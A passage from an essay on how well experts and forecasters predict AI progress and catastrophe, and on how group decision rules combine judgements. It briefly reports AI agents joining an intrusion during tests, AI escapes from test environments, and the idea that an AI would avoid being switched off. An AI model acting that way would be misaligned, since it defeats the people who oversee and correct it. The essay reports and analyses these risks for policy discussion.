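The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not overall, and the questions on climate technology help to explain why. The climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were right about AI but wrong about green technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or they may have been optimistic about it, as specialists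 usually are, and progress happened to be fast.

### The record since 2025

People close to the technology have also made more accurate forecasts recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but Todd thinks anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

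Some forecasts were far off. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of the year, but the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

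Todd is not neutral, since he has long argued that very powerful AI might come soon, and he chose which forecasts to score. But he reports his own failures, and most of his figures are easy to check. Insiders have the better record of forecasting AI's capabilities.

The record does not favour all computer scientists. The researchers who expected to wait until 2054 had all published at leading conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 such researchers in October 2023. The respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found a year before. But they did not give even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 69 years later. People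 with a settled method for predicting AI would not give such answers. The company leaders probably had the advantage of seeing unreleased models and knowing how much their companies planned to spend on the next ones.

Experts whose forecasts proved right may also have been lucky. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will be right whenever progress is rapid. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. Good forecasts over 18 months are evidence of skill, but they cover only one period, in which anyone who expected rapid progress was bound to do well.

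Forecasters agreed much more about AI's effects on society than about its capabilities. Todd says that he and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and that they were right. Insiders had no obvious advantage in predicting these effects.

#### The experts' panel

Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May round. Respondents estimated when AI would manage software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In the tournament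 three and a half years earlier, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

Both groups again underestimated the pace of progress. They expected the longest task that AI could do at that success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey had closed.

The panel also considered artificial general intelligence, which the Institute defined as AI that can outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it arrives this century, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047. These dates are for when most panel members would agree that such AI exists, which may not be when it first exists. The Institute had to correct its report of an earlier result, in *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader spotted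 a similar confusion.

#### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had hardly changed.

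Three months later the forecasts changed a great deal. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

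That last milestone is harder than the one the panel's median expert expected in 2050, so at least one group of well-informed people is badly wrong. The revision relies heavily on METR's estimate, which is partly guesswork, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. But the episode shows how much private information matters. Lifland and colleagues had studied the subject for years from outside the labs, and one report about what was happening inside a lab changed their forecast by more than a year.

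### Forecasts that nobody can score

The forecasts discussed so far are about what AI can do, but the most alarming forecasts from insiders are about catastrophe. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the number makes a guess sound scientific. Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

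The 10 per cent forecast would not be proved wrong if AI had not killed everyone by 2036, because it allowed a 90 per cent chance of that outcome, and nobody would be left to check it if AI had. Researchers could learn something from smaller disasters or near misses, but they would still have to decide how much they can infer from those about extinction.

The tournament gives little support for trusting company leaders about catastrophe just because they were right about capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

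Still, the two subjects are connected, since someone who expects weak AI will also expect little danger from it. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. So people who underestimated progress should probably have worried more than they did. But even when both groups assumed the same progress, the experts' figure was six times the superforecasters'. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about something else, such as whether people would notice a dangerous system in time, or whether it would have any reason to harm them.

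The phrasing of a question may affect the answer as much as anything the respondent knows. When the Institute asked a sample of the public about the risk of extinction, people who answered with odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered with percentages. One of its employees thought the tournament's participants would have been less swayed by the format. That seems likely, but an effect even a thousandth as large would be enough to erase the gap between experts and superforecasters.

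### Are the sceptics uninformed?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence that people who dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe do so because they have not studied it. If so, the members of a wider panel might only need to read about the subject first. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were safety researchers.

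The experts' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. He found that 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an intelligent agent will pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its final goal is. For example, an AI system that runs a warehouse cannot ship parcels once somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off even if nobody taught it to value survival. And 58 per cent knew little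 or nothing about scalable oversight, which means methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than the people in charge. If a model writes a program too long for any engineer to read, a second model might search it for faults and show an engineer the worst ones.

People who knew these terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

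His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that others overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, and they probably included most of the safety researchers, many of whom Field had recruited through a fellowship on AI safety. People who worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come before the knowledge.

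People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, although far fewer knew the name for the theory that predicts this. The worried respondents were slightly less familiar than the others with standard concepts in machine learning. A sceptic could use this to make an argument about as good as the original one, that people fear AI because they do not understand how it works.

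To test his explanation, Field gave each participant a short text to read, either a warning about advanced AI or an ordinary news story that did not mention extinction. Hardly anyone's opinions changed. People can't learn much from five minutes of reading, but the superforecasters in the tournament argued with specialists for four months and did not change their views much either. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI work together to find which events before 2030 would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, knew the arguments but did not believe them, and put the chance at 0.12 per cent.

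Ignorance probably explains some scepticism among researchers who have never thought about the subject, but it does not explain the disagreement among those who have. Many experts also take the risks seriously. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Policymakers who adopted that majority view would overrule the labs' present plans.

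### What to do with unreliable odds

Nobody can give a trustworthy probability that AI will cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should therefore not base decisions on such numbers.

They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways. An insurer estimates the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. An astronomer can use physical theory to estimate the chance of a giant asteroid strike from the frequency of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend with a good track record.

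Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record is almost no evidence of how well a forecaster judges very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who differs only in never going below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two forecast separate sets of events under a common scoring rule, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95 per cent chance of scoring better. If they forecast the same events, each would need roughly 100,000, but nobody has that long a record either.

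Their deeper objection is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine, and "an expert feels that it is 10 per cent" is not one. They give the example of stopping companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, which would burden many people now to prevent a speculative harm.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, disagrees. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has a professional interest, but she is surely right that probabilities can be useful to policymakers even for unusual events. A government that decides not to restrict a model also relies on a view of the danger. If officials write down their estimate, say 1 in 1,000, others can at least challenge it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary tournaments suit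 the subject badly and propose combining questions whose answers will soon be known with new methods for long-term questions. This may eventually help, but governments cannot use it to decide what to do this year.

#### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) draws almost the opposite lesson in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He thinks people in any hazardous activity follow the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalls Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who warned the day before the *Challenger* launch that the cold might make the shuttle's seals fail. Boisjoly's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled him under pressure from NASA. With seven people on board, even a modest chance that he was right should have been enough to stop the launch.

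Price suggests commercial flying as a very rough standard for AI risk. He estimates one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and treats that rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everybody. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times higher. The AI experts' figure is also far above the limit, so on this view it hardly matters which group is right. Anyone who dismisses the danger would need to be almost certain that it isn't real, and Price doubts that the dismissive experts have allowed for the chance that they are mistaken.

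The rule needs some limit, or governments would have to prepare for every disaster anyone could imagine, such as the alien invasion that Narayanan and Kapoor mention. Price would presumably answer that some leading AI scientists are warning about AI, while qualified people are not warning about aliens. That is a fair reply, but it relies on experts' judgement in an area where they have no track record.

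A harder problem is that precautions can also have disastrous side effects. Worldwide surveillance to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI might help a dictator stay in power permanently. Nobody can reliably estimate that probability either, and by Price's rule a small chance would be enough to take it seriously. People who follow the rule would therefore take both dangers seriously, but they couldn't use it to decide which to accept.

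This makes the two positions more compatible than they first appear. Price mainly asks people to take the risk seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to burdensome restrictions. Suppose informed estimates of the risk run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. A rule that labs must report escapes from test environments imposes little burden and might be worth having even at 1 in 10,000, so nobody needs to settle the true figure first. A ten-year ban on training larger models might be justified only if the risk were above 1 in 20. Some of the estimates would justify the ban and others would not, and no expert has a good enough record to choose between them.

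The disagreement over measures like the ban is about who bears the burden of proof. Price places it on people who want to dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it could kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on governments that want to restrict what people do. Better forecasts would reduce the number of cases in which this matters, but forecasting skill cannot settle the choice, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, a problem known as inductive risk.

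## When adding more people improves a judgement

When no expert has a good enough record to settle a question alone, it seems sensible to combine several people's answers. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on this idea when they argue that democratic procedures produce better decisions. Mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely when combining answers helps. Much depends on how good each person's judgement is and whether people tend to make the same mistakes. The rule for turning opinions into a decision matters just as much, because a bad rule can make a group of five far more dangerous than any one of its members.

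### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. He assumed that one answer is correct, that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Under those conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (leaving aside ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as it grows.

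If three people vote on whether a model can break into a hospital's network, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent.

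By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes a majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 35 per cent of the time, in a group of 11 about 25 per cent, and in a group of 101 about 2 per cent. Even sensible people can be wrong more often than right on some questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a climate panel voting on whether temperatures will rise by 2.3 degrees. If that is the true figure, most members will probably still vote no, because the evidence fits many nearby figures equally well.

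Newcomers can also make a group's judgement worse when they do better than chance but worse than the existing members. Suppose two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time join a tester who is right 80 per cent of the time. If all three vote, the majority is right only 74.4 per cent of the time, because the colleagues sometimes outvote her when she is right. With two colleagues at 70 per cent, the majority would be right 82.6 per cent of the time. A group that knew everybody's record could give her vote more weight. With the best possible weights, a group made up of her and four colleagues at 60 per cent would overrule her only if all four disagreed with her. But groups rarely have such records, and people who choose members by their qualifications may exclude some of the better judges.

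Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the group decides, such as whether a model can break into a network. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct answer to how many delayed operations are as bad as six months without a useful product. If there isn't one, a large vote may still be fair, but it cannot be accurate.

### Shared mistakes

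Real voters rarely make independent mistakes. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but they may have read the same misleading report or learned the same method from the same teachers. A hot courtroom can also make several jurors careless at once.

Shared evidence limits how accurate a large group can be. Suppose the evidence is good three times out of four, and each voter is then right 70 per cent of the time. When the evidence is misleading, each voter is right only 30 per cent of the time. Overall, each voter is right 60 per cent of the time. If 101 such voters erred independently, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But because they share the same evidence, the majority is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right only about 75 per cent of the time. A million voters would do barely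 better. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result in 2013. Under their assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but no group can be right more often than its shared evidence is good.

Something similar happens when people estimate a number and take the average. Statisticians measure the size of errors by their variance, which is the average squared error when people do not lean towards guessing too high or too low. If n people each have an error variance of σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the variance of the average is

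σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is zero, the variance is σ²/n, the result Lewis used to argue that an average of 100 judgements is about ten times as accurate as one. If ρ is 0.5, the variance for 100 people is 0.505σ². Two people whose errors were independent would do slightly better, with a variance of 0.5σ². Adding thousands more people to the 100 would never bring the variance below 0.5σ².

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both the AI experts and the superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI test results that later came true. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have been more accurate than relying on the superforecasters alone but less accurate than relying on the experts, and the average would still have been too low for each result.

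### One outsider on a panel of insiders

The same formula can show whether a particular outsider is worth inviting. Three engineers at a lab are estimating how many months hackers will need to copy a new capability. Each engineer's error has a variance of 1, so a typical error is about one month. They rely on the same tests, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The error of their average has a variance of 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 0.87, which is only slightly better than one engineer alone. A fourth similar engineer would reduce it only to 0.85.

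Now suppose the lab invites a specialist in cybercrime instead. She is a worse judge than any of the engineers, with an error variance of 2, but her errors are unrelated to theirs and she does not lean either way. If all four estimates count equally, the variance of the average is

(9 × 0.87 + 2)/16 = 0.61

The weaker judge therefore improves the panel about fifteen times as much as another engineer would. With equal weights, she would make it worse only if her variance were above about 6, which means a typical error of about two and a half months. Even then, if the panel knew how reliable everyone was, it could still gain a little by giving her a small weight, as long as she was unbiased and independent.

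These figures depend heavily on her independence. If she had formed her view partly from the lab's own publications, so that her errors had a correlation of 0.5 with each engineer's, the variance of the equally weighted average would be 0.88. That is slightly worse than leaving her out, because she would add her own errors and do little to correct the engineers'.

Bias can undo the benefit too. If the specialist's errors were independent but she guessed two months too high on average, the average squared error would be 0.86, so she would hardly help. If instead the engineers were all a month too optimistic, adding more engineers like them would not correct the error, and an unbiased outsider would help even more than in the original case.

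Nobody knows these correlations exactly for real panels on AI, although past forecasts can give a rough idea. But the calculation shows that a lab should look for people with independent sources of information. A criminologist with her own data may help more than a brilliant engineer from the next office, but a criminologist may not help at all if she gets all her information about AI from that office.

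### Does diversity trump ability?

Some scholars have made the stronger claim that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and wants to hire 20 to solve a hard problem. They described conditions under which 20 applicants picked at random would do better than 20 of the top scorers.

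In a simulation to test this idea, simple programs searched for high numbers on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each program had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved if it found a higher number, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. The next program then started from that point. With step lengths of up to 12, a team of the ten best programs reached 92.56 on average, while a team of ten chosen at random reached 94.53. The best programs tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck at the same points.

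Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain this result. It has four main assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can always find the best solution.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

They then draw solvers from the pool at random and prove that, for some group sizes, a random group will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

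*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how adding a different solver can help. There are four possible solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points after rescaling. The first solver can turn 25 into 50 and 75 into 100, but cannot improve 50. The second can only turn 50 into 75, and the third can only turn 25 into 50. The first is the best individual, with an average result of 75 against about 69 for each of the others, but ten copies of it still get stuck at 50. The first and second solvers together always reach 100. Adding the third to that pair doesn't improve the result, although it does as well alone as the second.

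#### Thompson's critique and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can be equally good, because solvers might then swap one for the other without making progress. Ruling out ties repairs the proof, but Thompson thought the repaired theorem merely restated its assumptions. It already assumes that the whole pool together always finds the best answer and that the best solver alone sometimes doesn't.

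The theorem also requires unlimited copies of each solver. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the 50 best results will produce 50 copies of the top solver. The varied group wins because it contains the top solver and the other five. An employer cannot hire 50 copies of her best applicant, and real people who are equally good at a job usually differ in some way.

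Thompson reproduced the simulation but thought the random team's success came from its randomness. When she chose teams to be as varied as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random team. She pointed out that this measure of difference between programs could equally be called "hostility", and that nobody would conclude from the simulation that companies should hire people who hate each other.

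Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) answered part of this in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They cite earlier replies by Page and by Daniel Kuehn, and agree that an extra condition for ties fixes the mathematical error. They ran the simulation on 1,000 random circles, and teams of nine random programs beat teams of the nine best on 97.6 per cent of the circles. Teams designed to cover as many different step lengths as possible beat the random teams, so Thompson's explanation was probably wrong. The designed teams did better because they had more ways to continue when one program got stuck.

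But Grim and colleagues found a more serious problem with using the simulation as an argument against experts. The values on each circle are random, so a program that does well on one circle is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. The "best" programs are just the luckiest, whereas expertise should carry over to similar problems. An expert in fuel efficiency, for example, should be able to judge last year's cars as well as this year's.

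Grim and colleagues therefore made the circles smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values and methods that worked well on one circle tended to work well on others. Beyond a certain smoothness, teams of the best programs won by a small margin. When the researchers allowed a much larger range of step lengths, random teams won again. Neither result shows which kind of problem AI policy is. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a separate replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when.

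#### From the theorem to democracy

Hélène Landemore bases her proposals for citizens' assemblies partly on fairness, but she has also used the theorem to argue that inclusive groups make better decisions. In her view, nobody knows in advance which perspectives a political problem will require, so the safest way to get them is to include everyone, or a random sample of everyone.

Romaniega objects that politics does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that all the solvers agree about which solutions are better, but citizens often disagree about this. It also assumes that no solver ever makes things worse, but voters and legislators sometimes do. Together, the assumptions imply that a large enough random group will always reach the right answer unanimously, and no parliament has done this. He argues that if the theorem did apply to politics, it would support rule by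 knowledgeable people, because it relies so much on ability. He still regards diversity as one important factor among others.

These objections defeat the claim that mathematics has proved democracy wiser than expert rule, but not the more modest point that a group gets stuck only where all its members do. An accident investigator is worth adding to a panel of engineers if she can make progress when they can't, even if, working alone, she would do worse than any of them. This is easier to check than a general claim about diversity, because we can ask which step she would improve. It also gives less support to choosing people by lot, since a random person may know nothing that helps solve the problem.

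Thompson's complaint about copies is weaker now that AI systems do so much work, because a company that runs a thousand agents from its best model does have a team of near-identical solvers. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that developers should build teams of different AI models instead. They point out that a model asked to criticise its own answer will often miss the gap in its training that caused the mistake. Changing the instructions helps a little, but they expect more independent errors from models with different training data or designs.

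This is plausible, but Singer and Garzino Demo do not test it. They argue for it from older simulations and research on human groups. They also write that Hong and Page proved that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems, which is close to the broad reading that Singer and his colleagues called a mistake in 2019.

### Keeping disagreement alive

A group can start with varied opinions and lose that variety too early. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of stomach ulcers, which for decades some doctors blamed on excess acid and others on bacteria. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. A few kept working on it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the evidence that began to prove them right.

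The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models to study how this happens. His simulated scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one that is better. Each uses whichever treatment looks better to her, and learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If everybody hears from everybody, a run of unlucky results can lead them all to abandon the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, the group takes longer to agree but more often chooses the better treatment.

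Suppose the new treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and the old one cures 50 per cent. A trial of the new treatment on ten patients will cure fewer than five of them about 17 per cent of the time. If everyone abandons the treatment after hearing one such result, they will never discover their mistake. If five teams each finish a trial of that size before sharing results, the chance that the treatment cures fewer than half of the 50 patients is only about 6 per cent.

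Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor narrowed Zollman's result in 2017. They found that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, for example when there are few scientists, small trials and little difference between the treatments. In easier cases, the delay it causes brings little benefit. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, distinguish between what people know and what they are good at. In their simulations, mixing people with different abilities was always best, but grouping people with similar knowledge worked better in the long run because it preserved differences between the groups.

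A panel on AI risk could have engineers and economists prepare their estimates separately before anyone sees the others' figures. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends the same for AI agents that review scientific work, along with a record of which model each agent uses. He notes that about 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the intrusion. Their agreement on a plan was very weak evidence that it was acceptable, because they had been talking to one another and probably shared many of the same faults.

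### When one person can act alone

The groups discussed so far combine their members' opinions before acting. In many important cases, though, any one member can act without the others. A scientist can publish a dangerous discovery even if all her colleagues would keep it secret, and a lab can release a model that nobody can withdraw.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this leads to too much action, even if everyone wants what is best for the world. Suppose five labs could each release the same powerful model for anyone to download. A release would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each lab makes its own estimate of that value, with an error that has a standard deviation of 1 and is as likely to be too high as too low, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero.

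A single lab will make this mistake about 16 per cent of the time, since its error has to exceed one standard deviation. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, so at least one will release the model about 58 per cent of the time. If the labs averaged their estimates and acted together, the standard deviation of the error would fall to 0.45, and they would wrongly release the model only about 1 per cent of the time.

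The labs have the same information and the same good intentions in both cases. When they average their estimates, one lab's excessive optimism tends to cancel another's pessimism. When each acts alone, only the most optimistic estimate matters, and the highest of five estimates is usually too high. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else thought the item was worth less, so the winner may have paid too much.

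Bostrom and colleagues give the wild rabbit in Australia as a historical example. Many landowners could have introduced rabbits, but hardly any rabbits lived wild there by the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a single grazier imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

#### Lifting the curse

Sharing information is the most obvious remedy, but people may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as with the cryptographic attacks of 2026. Someone who cannot consult the others can ask what she would believe if her estimate were the most favourable of all, since her decision matters only in that case. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the only person able to act should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each person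 if two could act, and to 1 if four could.

People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though nobody would accept that rule. A majority vote works better and is easier to defend. In the example of the five labs, a majority would wrongly favour release about 3 per cent of the time.

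Who should vote is less obvious. The simplest answer is everyone who can act, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot act because they thought the project was a bad idea and never pursued it. This applies strongly to AI, since someone who considers frontier models too dangerous to build is unlikely to have founded a frontier lab. A vote among the labs would therefore leave out many of the people most likely to object. Bostrom and colleagues also consider extending the vote to everyone the decision affects, mainly for moral reasons, but do not settle the question.

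The main objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Many scientific and political advances also began with people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some encouragement was useful. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites their concession about history as a reason to reject their advice.

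Both sides have a point, and they may be thinking of different actions. An employee who reveals that her lab ignored safety warnings usually does limited harm if she is mistaken. A lab that releases a model capable of designing a dangerous virus might do irreversible damage, so the case for consulting others first is much stronger for the lab.

### Vetoes

Giving several people a veto, the power to block a decision that the others support, creates the same problem in reverse. If a proposal has a true value of +1, each of the five judges will wrongly think it harmful about 16 per cent of the time. If any one of them can block it, it will be blocked 58 per cent of the time. With ten veto-holders, it will be blocked 82 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can block most resolutions. National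 interests explain many of those vetoes, but some may come from honest disagreement about what would help.

For five independent judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Good act (+1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any of the five can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any of the five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
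| Any two of the five can veto | 0.3% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Average above zero | 1% | 1% |

When a harmful act would be catastrophic, a group can be just as cautious without giving anyone a veto as with one. If the five judges average their estimates and go ahead only when the average is above about 0.66, they let harmful acts through as rarely as a single veto does, which is almost never, and they reject 23 per cent of good acts instead of 58. The veto wastes information because it lets one judge's mild doubt outweigh four colleagues' strong support, whereas the average uses all five estimates.

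### Matching the group to the rule

The decision rule also determines whether independent judges are an advantage. Suppose the five judges had all trained in the same place, so that their errors had a correlation of 0.8. If they averaged their estimates, they would wrongly approve the harmful act 14 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for independent judges. But if any judge could act alone, the harmful act would go ahead about 30 per cent of the time with similar judges and 58 per cent with independent ones, because a more varied group is more likely to include someone wrong enough to approve it. If any judge could veto, good acts would be blocked at the same rates.

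The case for inviting outsiders is strongest when a panel pools its members' estimates. Outsiders help most if they form a view before hearing everyone else's, and if they have their own evidence or can make progress where the insiders are stuck. Different backgrounds alone are not enough, since a lawyer and an economist who both relied on a lab's press releases may make the same mistake. If each new member can release or block an AI system alone, a broader panel can easily be worse than a narrow one, however good the newcomers are.

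People may exaggerate when their estimates are pooled. A member who privately values a proposal at −1 can report −10 to pull the average down, which gives her something close to a veto. Taking the middle estimate instead of the average largely prevents this, but it is slightly less accurate when everyone is honest.

All these calculations assume that the members want the same outcome and disagree only about how to reach it. A veto can also protect people whose losses the others would ignore. If a town refuses to let a company test delivery robots on the streets where its children play, it may fully understand the proposal but have more to lose than an outsider who thinks the proposal is good.

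## What happens when ordinary people deliberate on technology

Residents of a town can understand delivery robots well enough to reject them, but critics of public participation doubt that they could judge genetic engineering, let alone frontier AI. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, asked a small group of residents to decide whether a new kind of genetic research was safe. Scientists had considered the same research among themselves eighteen months earlier, so we can compare the two groups' judgments.

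### The scientists at Asilomar

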